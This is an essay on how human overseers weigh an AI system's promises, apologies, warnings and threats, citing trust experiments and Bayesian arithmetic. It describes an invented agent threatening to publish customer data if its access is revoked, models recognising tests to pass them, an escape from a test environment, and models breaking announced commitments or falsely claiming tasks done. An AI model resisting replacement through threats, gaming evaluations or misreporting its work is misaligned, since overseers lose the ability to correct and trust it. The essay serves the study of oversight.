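# How human overseers weigh an AI system's cooperative and threatening signals

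## What are an AI's cooperative and threatening signals, and who judges them?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people watch what an AI system does and step in when it causes harm or seems about to. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring, which means checking the system's behaviour against some standard, and intervening, which may mean correcting an output, halting a process or retraining the system. An overseer is a person with the job or the power to judge an AI system's conduct and to approve, correct, restrict or stop it.

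Overseers judge an AI system partly by its results and partly by what it writes. The language models behind today's chatbots produce text that reads as a promise, an apology, a confession, a warning or, occasionally, a threat. An overseer has to decide how much each should raise or lower her opinion of the system, and she can err in either direction.

The following log is invented. A company has set an AI agent (a language model that can also run commands on a computer) to move its customer records into a new database, and an engineer approves each step. Over one afternoon the agent produces four messages:

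- 13:05. "I will ask you before I delete anything."
- 14:20. "I copied the March invoices twice. That was my mistake, and the totals on your dashboard have been wrong since 13:40."
- 15:10. "Please don't approve the next step yet. The noon backup is corrupt, and if the transfer fails you will lose eleven years of records."
- 16:45, after the engineer mentions that another system will take over the job. "If you revoke my access, I will publish the customer list."

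### Alarming content and hostile acts

The log contains a promise, an admission of a mistake, a warning and a threat. The engineer would probably feel the same alarm at 15:10 and at 16:45, since both messages describe a disaster that has not happened yet. But the message about the backup lets her prevent the disaster, while the message about the customer list uses a disaster to take a decision away from her. An act can therefore help or oppose the overseer whether its content is pleasant or alarming. An honest warning, such as a report of the system's own failure, has alarming content but helps the overseer.

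A pleasant message can also be harmful. Suppose that at 15:10 the agent had instead written, "Your migration plan is excellent and everything has gone through cleanly." This would have been the most pleasant message of the day, but because the backup was corrupt, it might have done more damage than the threat, which at least puts the engineer on her guard. An overseer who judges messages only by how alarming they are will rate the agent lower for the warning than for the flattery.

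A cooperative signal is an output that offers or shows cooperation, such as a promise, concession, apology, honest admission or honest warning. A threatening signal is an output that threatens harm, resists oversight or reveals an intention to do either. A promise counts as a cooperative signal even if the system later breaks it, which is why overseers have to weigh such signals. An output can also be both cooperative and threatening. If an engineer asks an AI agent whether it would resist replacement and it truthfully says yes, the answer is threatening because it reveals an intention to resist, and cooperative because it honestly tells her something she needs to know.

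### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists have a theory of how much a promise like the one at 13:05 should count, which *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) sets out for general readers. Cheap talk is a message that requires no sacrifice from the sender and doesn't commit the sender to anything. A costly signal is an act that a sender with bad intentions would have to sacrifice too much to imitate.

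Farrell and Rabin illustrate the theory with a firm, Rayco, that wants to hire Sally for one of two jobs. The demanding job suits a person of high ability and the undemanding job a person of low ability. Sally knows her own ability, but Rayco thinks high and low are equally likely. In the simplest version, Sally prefers the job that suits her, so she has no reason to lie and Rayco can take her word. Farrell and Rabin then change one number, so that the demanding job pays well enough to give a low-ability Sally 2 units of benefit, against 1 from the job that suits her. Sally will now claim high ability whether or not she has it, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim. Given even odds, the demanding job is worth 0.5 to Rayco on average and the undemanding job 1.5, so Rayco offers the undemanding job, and a high-ability Sally loses out because Rayco can't rely on her claim.

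So free words can carry information, but only as far as the interests of speaker and listener line up. (Where they line up partly, Farrell and Rabin add, vague claims can still inform.)

An AI system under oversight may be in the position of the second Sally. Operators who learned that a system had dangerous goals would have good reason to shut it down, so, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues, a sufficiently intelligent system with such goals would benefit from hiding them. A safe system and a dangerous one would then make the same promise. This argument applies only to systems with such goals, but promises can also lose their value for more ordinary reasons. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) asked three openly downloadable models how they would handle a conflict between company policy and pressure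 to break it. They then gave each model a workplace decision from one of 12 regulated fields and pushed back against its choice. Over 5,760 runs, all three models professed commitment to the rules at about the top of the scale, but compliance under pressure differed significantly between some of them. Overseers cannot identify the reliable systems from a statement that every system makes. No human overseers took part, so the experiment provides evidence about the value of such promises, but not about how much people believe them.

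Almost everything a language model produces is cheap talk in this sense. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) describes text as a model's native form of action, and a reassuring sentence is as easy to generate as a menacing one. What a model says also doesn't usually bind what it does next. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told nine leading models which move they had publicly announced in a simple economic game, then let them choose in private. Averaged over the models, the choice differed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios. Because the researchers assigned the announcements rather than letting the models write their own, I would not read this figure as the rate at which models break promises in ordinary use.

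Apologies have the same weakness. *From Apology to Action* (2026) reproduces selected exchanges between language-model agents. In one, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 expresses a wish to rebuild trust, and both players then cooperate. In another, Anthropic's Claude proposes that both sides cooperate, then defects while its partner cooperates. Because the examples are selected, they can't establish how often either outcome occurs, but they show that similar words can precede opposite conduct.

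An AI system can make a promise it has no way to keep, without any bad intention. A chatbot that answers a request with "I will remind you tomorrow" may have no way to run tomorrow. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave 293 requests of this sort to models that had no tools and no information about their own set-up. Four small open models promised something impossible, or reported it as already done, in 45.9% of responses. A frontier model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did so in 4.4%, though it also judged its own replies. Where a scheduling tool does exist, Tang and colleagues ask whether the model called it in the same turn as the promise. An overseer can check that call, so it is better evidence than the promise itself.

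Costly signals are harder to picture for a machine. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, a brief from a Georgetown University policy centre, describes how governments make pledges credible by accepting political, reputational or monetary losses if they back down. An AI agent has no elections or savings to lose. The nearest equivalent is probably to give up an option. For example, the agent in the log could have handed back its permission to delete files at 13:05. This would have slightly inconvenienced an honest agent but prevented one that planned a deletion from carrying it out.

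A signal can be credible because it is hard to fake, even if sending it requires little sacrifice. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), which is about AI companies, cites a mathematical model by Rosenstock and O'Connor in which players may apologise after cheating. Cooperation survives false apologies if apologising requires a sacrifice or is hard to fake, provided the same players meet often enough. A record of conduct also adds credibility, as Lorè, Zhu and Heydari note from earlier research in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026). An engineer who has watched an agent ask permission forty times learns more from those requests than from the agent's promise.

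The threat at 16:45 took as little effort to produce as the promise, but the two don't necessarily deserve equal weight, because a system with something to hide has a reason to make promises and avoid threats. How the overseer should respond depends on how the signal's likelihood ratio (how much more probable the signal is from an untrustworthy system than from a trustworthy one) compares with her response threshold (how much evidence of a problem she requires before acting).

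### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is the overseer's attitude that the system will behave well when she stands to suffer if it does not. This definition adapts one from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how people use automated machinery. Trustworthiness is the property of the system that would justify trust. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, argue that the two must be kept separate, since people often trust systems that do not merit it and refuse to trust some that do. Reliance is what the overseer does, such as accepting an output without checking it. An engineer who approves a deletion without reading it is relying on the agent, whether or not she trusts it.

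Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, report that some philosophers reserve genuine trust for persons, who can betray us, and say we can only rely on machines. Paaßen and colleagues also describe a health insurer that uses a certified risk-scoring system to set premiums. A customer may reasonably distrust the scores even if the system passes every test, because the insurer earns more when the scores are high. Signals from a system cannot remove grounds for distrust that lie with the people who deploy it.

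Trust and reliance can move in opposite directions. In the programming site Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of more than 49,000 software developers, the share using or planning to use AI tools rose from 76% to 84% in a year, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). Trust in the tools' accuracy fell from 40% to 29%, though a separate breakdown from the same survey gives 33% who trust it and 46% who distrust it. Use is only a rough measure of reliance, since a developer who checks every line uses the tool without depending on it much. Lee and See describe the opposite case, in which operators trust a machine and mean to use it but have no time to switch it on. Answers to a questionnaire about trust and actual behaviour are therefore poor guides to each other.

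Calibration is the match between how much an overseer trusts a system and how trustworthy it is. Lee and See give examples of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. In oversight, the corresponding errors are misses, where the overseer fails to act against bad behaviour, and false alarms, where she acts against sound behaviour. Lee and See also describe a subtler fault called poor resolution, where an overseer's trust may barely change between a very capable system and a weak one. Her trust is then about right on average but of little use in telling the two apart.

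Negativity bias is the tendency to give bad information more weight than equally informative good information. An engineer with this bias would lower her rating of the agent more for one corrupt backup than she would raise it for one sound backup, even if the two were equally informative.

Trust asymmetry is the pattern in which a bad event lowers trust more than a comparable good event raises it. An overseer might show this pattern because of negativity bias, or because they correctly recognize that the bad event was more informative.

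### Four kinds of overseer

Gaube and colleagues use the word oversight only for people whom an organisation has designated and trained for it. That definition suits a hospital, but it excludes the public and the customer who clicks "approve" on an agent's request, though both can restrict what an AI system does.

The user who approves an agent's steps is in the engineer's position. She sees the proposed command, the agent's explanation of it and perhaps a log of earlier steps, and she can allow the step, refuse it or end the session. She sees the agent's promises, admissions and threats first-hand. Judging them is difficult because the explanation comes from the system she is judging, and she often has only seconds to read it.

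A domain expert who uses AI advice can check the output against their own knowledge. Gaube and colleagues describe a radiologist whose software highlights suspect regions of a head scan and gives a probability of bleeding. She can look at the scan herself and overrule the software for that patient, but retraining it is up to its developers, who monitor its performance over many cases. The signals she gets are mostly scores and highlighted regions, which are much less dramatic than the invented log.

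Evaluators work for an AI developer or a testing institute. They can run the same model through thousands of staged situations, read its written reasoning and sometimes inspect its internal computations. Their findings can delay a release or send a model back for more training. Unlike the radiologist, they have to deal with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. They also have to convince other people. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that even a well-supported reading of a model's internals would not persuade decision-makers to take strong action, and that the case must rest on behaviour that many people can understand.

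The public sees the least and depends on what others choose to pass on. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI disclosed the events publicly and to the European regulator. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) observes that the media often sensationalise research on scheming, in which a model deliberately misrepresents its abilities or intentions. Members of the public can stop using a product, complain, or press for laws, but these responses work slowly and seldom affect a particular model.

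The same threat would look different from each of these positions. The engineer would see it once, during real use, with her own customer list at stake. An evaluator might find it in three of a thousand staged runs and know exactly what provoked it. A newspaper reader might see the threat quoted without learning that the other runs produced nothing like it.

Evidence on how these people judge comes from trust experiments with automated aids, economic games against machines, studies of people supervising AI agents, and records of how developers responded when their own models behaved alarmingly. Most of this work tests only one kind of signal. An experiment on promises, for example, does not show how the same person would have judged a threat from the same machine. There seem to be no experiments that present both kinds of signal and then check people's judgments against the truth.

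## Does one failure cost more trust than one success earns?

The belief that trust is easier to lose than to gain is much older than AI, and one influential statement of it comes from research on nuclear power. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (1993) argued that public conflicts over risky technologies are a side effect of participatory democracy, not of ignorance or irrationality, and that social and technological changes that systematically destroy trust make them worse.

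Slovic ran a survey on this question and later made it available to other researchers in *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (Slovic, 1998). It presented 45 hypothetical news events about a fictitious nuclear power plant. Respondents considered each event in isolation and stated whether it would raise or lower their trust in the plant's management, and how strongly. According to the summary in *Vulnerability or resilience?* (Zhu, Yao and Jiang, 2023), bad news had a much greater effect than good news. Researchers now call this the asymmetry principle.

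The survey compares good and bad news about a power plant, which have no common unit, so a radiation leak may simply be a bigger event than a year without leaks. Respondents also treated each story as the only one, so the survey can't show what happens to trust after fifty good stories and two bad ones.

### Pharmacists and a fallible pill checker

*Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) measured trust in an AI system after every success and failure. The study recruited 50 licensed pharmacists in the United States for a simulated dispensing task. On each trial, the pharmacist saw a reference picture of the prescribed drug beside a picture of the filled vial, and accepted or rejected the vial. An image-recognition model also indicated whether the two matched.

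The model was normally 98.5% accurate, so Kim and colleagues chose a set of pictures on which it was right only about 79% of the time to get enough errors to study. They didn't alter its outputs, and 93% of its errors involved confusing pills of the same colour and shape.

Each pharmacist worked through three blocks of 100 trials, in an order that varied between pharmacists. In one block, the screen showed the model's verdict from the start. In another, the model responded only when it disagreed with the pharmacist's decision, prompting her to confirm or change it. The third block had no AI. After every trial with AI, the pharmacist learned whether she and the model had been right, then rated her trust in the model from 0 to 100. The change in trust was the new rating minus the previous one.

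On average, trust moved by 2.98 points after a correct prediction and by 15.80 points after an incorrect one. A failure therefore moved trust about 5.3 times as far as a success. If the steps always had these sizes, trust would hold level at the accuracy *p* where gains and losses cancel:

2.98 × *p* = 15.80 × (1 − *p*)

This gives *p* = 15.80 / 18.78, or about 84%. Trust would rise over time if the system was right more often than that, and fall if it was right less often. At the experiment's 79%, trust would fall by almost one point per trial, or nearly the whole length of the scale in a single block.

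The 84% is only a rough guide because the two averages measure the size of the changes but not their direction, and some pharmacists evidently lowered their rating after a success or raised it after a failure. When Kim and colleagues let rises and falls offset each other, the average gain after a correct prediction was 1.6 to 2.1 points, depending on the type of case and of assistance, and the average loss after an incorrect one was 9.6 to 17.8 points. The extremes of those ranges give a break-even accuracy of 82% to 92%.

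Trust also moved less with each repetition. Each success moved it 0.037 points less than the previous success, and each failure moved it 0.402 points less than the previous failure. At those rates, the reaction to a success would shrink by about 3 points over the 79 successes in a block, and the reaction to a failure by about 8 points over the 21 failures. Reactions to failure started out much larger, so a failure late in the block would still have moved trust several times as far as a success.

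The kind of failure mattered too. When the vial was right and the model wrongly objected to it, the loss depended on what the pharmacist had decided and when she saw the verdict:

- If she had correctly accepted the vial and the model then challenged her, trust fell by about 18 points.
- If the mistaken verdict had been on the screen from the start, it fell by about 16.
- If she had wrongly rejected the vial herself and the model silently agreed, it fell by about 11.

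Kim and colleagues suggest that pharmacists blamed the model less when they had made the same mistake themselves. But only 22 trials fell into that group. A challenge also interrupted the pharmacist's work, so annoyance at the interruption may explain some of the difference.

This is good evidence that experts react more to one failure of an AI tool than to one success. It is weaker evidence about oversight in general, because overseers seldom find out after every output whether the system was right. The experiment also measured how pharmacists felt about the model, not whether they then followed its advice. Errors were far more common than in normal use, and Kim and colleagues think rarer errors might stand out more.

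### Reading about a failure and living through one

Slovic's respondents read about events, while the pharmacists experienced them. Zhu and colleagues studied both kinds of information in two experiments in which Chinese students played a game with a safe option and a risky one. The safe option gave the student and a partner ¥10 each. The risky option gave either ¥15 to each, or ¥8 to the student and ¥22 to the partner. Some students believed that the partner, actually a computer program, would choose between these two splits, and others believed that a lottery would.

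In the first experiment, students rated their preference for the risky option on a nine-point scale, saw how it would have turned out, and rated it again. When the partner had chosen the split, a fair one raised the preference by 0.40 points and an unfair one lowered it by 1.32. This fits the asymmetry principle, though the difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.050). The difference is more striking because the unfair split left the student only ¥2 worse off than the safe option, while the fair split left her ¥5 better off. The students had put the chance of a fair split at slightly over one half, so neither outcome should have surprised them much more than the other.

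The asymmetry disappeared when a lottery replaced the partner. Students who saw a bad draw became slightly keener on the risky option. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the feeling of betrayal, which a lottery does not provoke.

In the second experiment, Zhu and colleagues showed students no outcome, but told them that the chance of a fair split was either 80% or 20%. They used only students who had guessed 50% beforehand, so the good and bad news were equally far from what the students expected. Where a partner made the choice, the average preference rose from 5.01 to 5.74 after good news and fell to 4.18 after bad news. The difference between the sizes of these changes (0.73 and 0.83) was not significant. The students' own estimates of how likely they were to get a fair split moved further from 50% after good news (to 68%) than after bad news (to 40%).

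People can react more to bad news than to good news even when they only read about it, so the difference between reading and experience doesn't fully explain when reactions are uneven. Slovic's respondents reacted much more to bad news, and so did the students in the second experiment who faced a lottery, whose preference fell by 1.67 points after bad news and rose by 0.47 after good news. The wording of the news may matter more. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which the asymmetry was weaker for general information, such as a company's policies, than for specific events. A figure of 80% or 20% is very general, and the two figures carry equal weight by design. Zhu and colleagues also used different students in each experiment and paid them with small gifts, so the contrast between the two experiments needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

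If the contrast holds, an engineer who reads that an agent succeeds at 80% of similar tasks may accept that figure, then lose most of her confidence when she watches it fail at one.

### Partners who get better or worse

An overseer often deals with the same system for months, and the system's behaviour may change in that time. In *How Adolescents and Adults Learn About Changes in the Trustworthiness of Others* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2021), 72 people played a repeated game with two computer-controlled partners. In each round the player received 5 yuan and could keep it or share it. If the player shared it, the partner received 15 yuan and either gave half back or kept everything. In the first half of the game, one partner returned money 70% of the time and the other 30%. In the second half, both returned it 50% of the time.

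The share of rounds in which players trusted the partner who improved rose by 16 percentage points among adolescents and 14 among adults, while the share for the partner who got worse did not change significantly in either group. Under the asymmetry principle, players should have done the opposite, withdrawing quickly from the worsening partner and warming slowly to the improving one.

Li and colleagues suggest that forgiveness makes sense where cooperation is profitable, but in this game it wasn't. Sharing with a partner who paid back half the time earned a player 3.75 yuan on average, against 5 yuan for keeping the money. Players were too lenient with the partner who got worse and too quick to return to the one who improved.

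Players' trustworthiness ratings showed the familiar asymmetry, in which trust falls more than it rises, although their choices showed the reverse. On a nine-point scale, the worsening partner's rating fell from 5.81 to 4.35 in the second half, while the improving partner's rose only from 3.58 to 4.01. In the first half, however, the good partner's rating had risen by 1.71 points and the bad partner's had fallen by only 0.67, so even the ratings were not consistently biased towards bad news.

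In a 50-round trust game, Hang, Ling and Liu found that 100 human players adjusted to how their partners behaved and reacted as strongly to unexpected gains as to unexpected violations. It may matter that the gains were unexpected too. People who trust a system expect it to succeed, so in most experiments a failure surprises them more than a success does. Some of what looks like a special sensitivity to bad news could be an ordinary reaction to surprise.

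### Recovery after a run of errors

Two experiments made a machine's advice worse for a while and then restored its quality. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) describes the first, in which 89 people estimated the proportions of blue and orange in a display. Participants gave an estimate, saw the machine's recommendation, gave a second estimate, and then learned the true answer.

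Love and colleagues measured reliance by how far people moved their estimates towards the recommendation. If *A* is the first estimate, *R* the recommendation and *B* the second estimate, the weight of advice is (*B* − *A*) / (*R* − *A*). It is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely.

At first the recommendations fell within 1.5 percentage points of the truth, and participants gave them an average weight of 0.57. For the next 20 trials the recommendations could miss by up to 10 points, and the weight dropped to 0.32. When accuracy returned to its original level, the weight rose to 0.46, so participants regained a little over half of the reliance they had lost. Their caution cost them accuracy. The average error of their second estimates was 1.58 points before the bad spell and 1.79 after it, even though their unaided first estimates had improved with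 practice. (The figure of 0.46 averages over the whole final phase, including the trials in which participants were still finding out that the advice was good again, so recovery by the end may have been more complete.)

The title of the work refers to a different finding. Love and colleagues wanted to know whether people discount advice that is far from their own estimate or begin to doubt themselves. The most common pattern was to take a weighted average of the two, with much the same weight however far apart they were. This rule best described 36 of the 89 participants in both accurate phases and 77 in at least one.

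Averaging describes how people combine two numbers, but it doesn't explain why the weight stayed lower after the bad spell. For that Love and colleagues offer a separate idea. Someone who believes that a machine's advice is always close to the truth has to revise that belief after one wide miss. Someone who believes that the advice is erratic learns little from one accurate recommendation, because erratic advice is sometimes accurate too. On this account trust can be quick to fall and slow to return without any emotional reaction to bad news. (Whether bad signals deserve the extra weight is a separate question.)

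Love and colleagues also cite an experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger, in which advice lost more weight when it went from accurate to average than it gained when it went from inaccurate to average. Li and colleagues used a similar design and found the opposite. This may be because the players in the money game were judging a partner's willingness to cooperate, while the advice-takers were judging a source's accuracy.

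The second experiment on recovery compared performance with stated trust. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) had 131 people sort images into two categories, first alone and then with advice from a pretend AI. Some sorted geometric shapes by hidden rules, and others judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. The advice was right about 90% of the time for three blocks of trials. Its accuracy fell to 75%, 60%, and then 45% over the next three blocks, and returned to 90% for the last three.

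Participants' performance rose and fell with the quality of the advice. Peters and Scharlau measured it with d′, a statistic that is 0 for someone who cannot tell the two categories apart and rises as they get better at it. d′ was 2.0 before the errors, fell to between 1.3 and 1.4 during them, and returned to 2.0 afterwards. Participants' reports of how much they used the advice also returned to the starting level. But their ratings of trust and distrust hardly changed when accuracy first fell to 75%, shifted after the further drops, and stayed there once the advice was good again.

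Peters and Scharlau conclude that trust fell and failed to recover, but their abstract describes a rise in trust, and the sign of the coefficient in their analysis also points to a rise. The experiment is therefore better evidence that trust ratings can diverge from use of the system than that a run of errors does lasting damage to trust.

### One failure and many

Much of the disagreement between these results eases once we separate the effect of a single event from the effect of a long series. Li and colleagues fitted a simple learning rule to their players' choices, and it is useful for showing how the two can differ. A player holds an expectation *P* that the partner will return the money. After each round in which she shares, she moves part of the way towards what happened:

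new *P* = old *P* + α × (outcome − old *P*)

The outcome is 1 if the partner returned the money and 0 if not. The learning rate, α, is the fraction of the gap that she closes. Li and colleagues compared three versions, and the one with separate learning rates for losses and gains fit best. For the worsening partner, the rates were 0.47 after a loss and 0.15 after a gain.

Suppose a player with these rates expects her partner to repay half the time. One betrayal lowers her expectation from 50% to 26.5%, while one repayment raises it to 57.5%, so the betrayal changes her expectation about three times as much.

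Over many rounds her expectation levels off, because the lower it gets, the less another betrayal can lower it and the more a repayment can raise it. With a partner who pays back half the time, her expectation *P* settles at about 24%, where gains and losses balance (0.15 × (1 − *P*) = 0.47 × *P*). She would keep underestimating the partner but would not lose trust completely. The real players did not withdraw from the worsening partner at all, so people can react strongly to single losses and still cooperate steadily overall.

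Under the same rule, failures can move trust more than successes do without any bias. Suppose a person learns at the same rate from successes and failures, and correctly expects a system to be right 79% of the time. Each success closes a fraction of the 21-point gap between her expectation and 100%, and each failure closes the same fraction of the 79-point gap between her expectation and zero. Her downward steps are about 3.8 times as large as her upward ones, but her trust stays level on average. If the pharmacists' ratings worked like estimates of accuracy, which Kim and colleagues did not test, this arithmetic would account for much of their ratio of 5.3.

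How often an AI succeeds or fails matters at least as much as how much each outcome changes trust. At its normal accuracy of 98.5%, the pill checker makes about 66 correct predictions for each error. Even if one error lowered trust as much as five successes raised it, the successes would far outweigh the error.

That holds only while the person keeps watching the system succeed. In the game that Li and colleagues ran, a player who kept her money did not learn what her partner would have done. The pharmacists, by contrast, had to finish their 100 trials whatever they thought of the model. Like the player who keeps her money, an overseer who switches an agent off after its first serious failure will see no later successes that might change her mind. One failure may then settle her opinion permanently, even if she reacted to it moderately.

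Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, reached a related conclusion with a computer model of people working alongside robots. His benchmark, which he attributes to a meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues, was a ratio of about 1.5 between trust lost through failures and trust gained through successes. Although his simulated workers lost more trust from each failure than they gained from each success, the ratio over whole scenarios was only 0.07 to 0.55. Kalluri explains this by the model's built-in ways of repairing trust, such as communication from the robot. The simulation shows that the ratio for single events can differ from the ratio over a whole scenario, but not that this happens in real teams. It also produced its highest trust for a robot that succeeded in only a third of its tasks, which is a reason to be careful with its numbers.

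One failure often lowers trust more than one success raises it, particularly when people experience the failure themselves and rate their trust immediately afterwards. The size of the difference varies widely, and it doesn't predict well whether people will still rely on the system a hundred tasks later.

All of these experiments concern mistakes or stingy partners. A misread pill is a sign of limited ability, and the pharmacists had no reason to think the model meant harm. The unfair split in Zhu and colleagues' game comes closest to a hostile act, and the students reacted more strongly when a partner chose it than when a lottery caused the same loss. This suggests that a threat from an AI system could lower trust more than an error does, because people may read the threat as a sign of intention. But a partner who keeps ¥22 has not threatened anyone or resisted being replaced, and none of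 these experiments measured how people respond to a machine that does either.

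## When does a threat deserve more weight than a promise?

A threat deserves more weight than a promise if it is stronger evidence about whether a system is trustworthy. An overseer who reacts more strongly to a threat may therefore be reasoning well. She shows negativity bias only if her opinion changes more than the evidence justifies, so we need a way to determine how much it should have changed before we call her biased.

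Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, provides one. It is easiest to use with odds. An overseer who sees a 5% chance that a system has bad intentions holds odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. When a signal arrives, she multiplies:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

A signal's likelihood ratio is its probability from a system with bad intentions divided by its probability from one with good intentions. A ratio above 1 should raise an overseer's suspicion, a ratio below 1 should lower it, and a ratio of 1 should leave it unchanged. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains, the two probabilities matter only through their ratio. A signal that 99% of bad systems send isn't evidence either way if 99% of good systems send it too.

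### A promise, a threat and a provoked threat

The numbers in this example are invented. Of 4,000 AI systems, 200 have bad intentions and the rest have good ones. An overseer in charge of one system can't tell which kind it is, so she starts by estimating a 5% chance that it has bad intentions.

| Signal | Bad systems that send it | Good systems that send it | Likelihood ratio | Chance of bad intentions afterwards |
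|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to cooperate | 90% (180) | 95% (3,610) | 0.95 | 4.7% |
| Threat in ordinary use | 10% (20) | 0.5% (19) | 20 | 51% |
| Threat in a test built to provoke it | 90% (180) | 80% (3,040) | 1.125 | 5.6% |

The promise hardly changes the overseer's opinion, since nearly every system makes it. A threat in ordinary use raises her suspicion tenfold. Although nine in ten bad systems never make one, it is strong evidence because good systems threaten even more rarely. Of the 39 systems that threaten, 20 are bad.

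The provoked threat may use exactly the same words, but if a test draws threats from four in five good systems, we learn little about a system from its threat. Holding back would be more informative. Only 20 bad systems hold back, compared with 760 good ones, so a system that holds back has a 2.6% chance of having bad intentions, provided the bad ones haven't recognised the test and behaved well on purpose.

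On these figures, even an unbiased overseer can react far more to bad news than to good. A threat in ordinary use raises her suspicion by 46 percentage points. The absence of a threat lowers it by less than half a point, to 4.5%, because most bad systems don't threaten either. Her reaction to a threat is about 100 times as large, but the two reactions balance across all the systems because only about 1% of them threaten.

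The pharmacists' stronger reactions to errors could be justified for the same reason. A pill checker whose accuracy has fallen to 79% is 14 times as likely to make an error as one working at its normal 98.5%, but the normal checker is only about 1.25 times as likely to give a correct answer. A pharmacist trying to work out which of the two she had would need about 12 correct answers to cancel out one error, though nobody asked the pharmacists to make this judgment.

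An experiment tests for bias more directly when its good and bad news deserve equal weight, as in the second experiment by Zhu and colleagues.

### How many promises cancel one threat?

Each promise in the example multiplies the odds of bad intentions by 90/95, and the threat in ordinary use multiplies them by 20. The number of promises *n* that would cancel the threat satisfies (95/90)^*n* = 20, so

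*n* = ln 20 / ln(95/90) ≈ 55

After one threat and about 55 promises, the overseer would be back at 5%.

This calculation treats the promises as independent, meaning that once we know whether a system is good or bad, one promise doesn't help us predict the next. Promises from a single model don't meet this condition. If training has given it a habit of promising, it will make the fifty-fifth promise as readily as the first, whatever its intentions. In the extreme case, where every system that promises once goes on promising, all 55 promises provide exactly as much evidence as one. Repeated threats from one model aren't independent either, so two threats don't multiply the odds by 400.

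*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the conclusion depends heavily on assuming that test results are independent. A company thinks its new coding assistant is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, meaning that it has goals its developers did not want. The company runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant only if it never writes insecure code. If a misaligned assistant misbehaves at random in 1% of cases, its chance of passing every test is 0.99^1000. A clean record then cuts the odds of misalignment from even to less than 1 in 20,000.

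Most of this reassurance disappears if there is even a small chance that a misaligned assistant can recognise tests and pass them all. If that chance is 10%, a misaligned assistant has at least a 10% chance of a clean record. The company is then left with about a 1 in 11 chance that the assistant is misaligned, and more tests of the same kind won't reduce it.

### Advice from someone with a stake

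How often a bad system makes promises depends on what it gains by them. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, set out a model of this problem that Oktar and colleagues developed for human advisers. The adviser cares about a weighted mix of two rewards:

joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × adviser's reward

Here λ is the adviser's benevolence, from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). The adviser tends to choose the statement that brings the higher joint reward if the listener takes it at face value. A vigilant listener asks how likely this adviser would be to say the same thing if it were false.

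For example, an adviser can recommend a product or stay silent. A good product gains the listener 1 unit, a bad one loses her 1 unit, and the adviser earns a commission of 1 unit on a sale. If the adviser follows these rewards fairly consistently (the model's β set at 2), the results are as follows:

- A purely altruistic adviser recommends 88% of good products and 12% of bad ones, so a recommendation is 7.4 times as likely for a good product.
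- An adviser with λ = 0.5 recommends 88% of good products and 50% of bad ones, which cuts the ratio to 1.8.
- If the commission for that same adviser rises to 3 units, the figures become 98% and 88%, and the ratio drops to 1.1.
- A purely selfish adviser recommends both equally often, so the recommendation carries no information.

A large enough commission makes even a fairly kind adviser's recommendation almost worthless as evidence. Overseers can discount an agent's promise for the same reason if the promise helps keep the agent running. That reason doesn't usually apply to a threat, because a bad system that wants to stay in use hurts its chances by making one.

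People seem to reason roughly this way. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites work by Oktar and colleagues in which a Bayesian model best described how people judged motivated advice. But it also cites a 2026 finding by Fang and colleagues that listeners fail to guard against speakers who exploit the listener's own reasoning about them. The discount can also be small. Wu and colleagues describe a game by Watson and Morgan in which players estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in a picture. Players moved 34% of the way towards another player's deliberate advice and 37% towards an answer they had secretly seen.

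An overseer who reads an agent's command log is like the player who secretly sees an answer. She should discount the log less than a message addressed to her, at least while the agent isn't choosing its commands to influence her.

### Bad acts and good performances

People also expect different behavior from different kinds of people, and these expectations serve as rough likelihoods. In 1979 the psychologists Reeder and Brewer proposed that people expect honest people to act honestly almost always, and dishonest people to act honestly when it suits them. Rusconi, Sacchi and colleagues (2017), in *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly*, describe later experiments that supported this. Participants thought a very dishonest person was more likely to try to act very honestly for a reward than a very honest person was to try to act very dishonestly. They had the opposite expectation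 about ability. They thought a very intelligent person could pass for a very unintelligent one, but doubted that a very unintelligent person could pass for a very intelligent one.

If these expectations are right, an honest act is weak evidence that someone is honest, because dishonest people also act honestly, but a gravely dishonest act is strong evidence that someone is dishonest. For ability, a brilliant performance is much more informative than a poor one. In 1989, Skowronski and Carlston developed this idea into a general account of diagnosticity, or how well an act distinguishes one kind of person from another.

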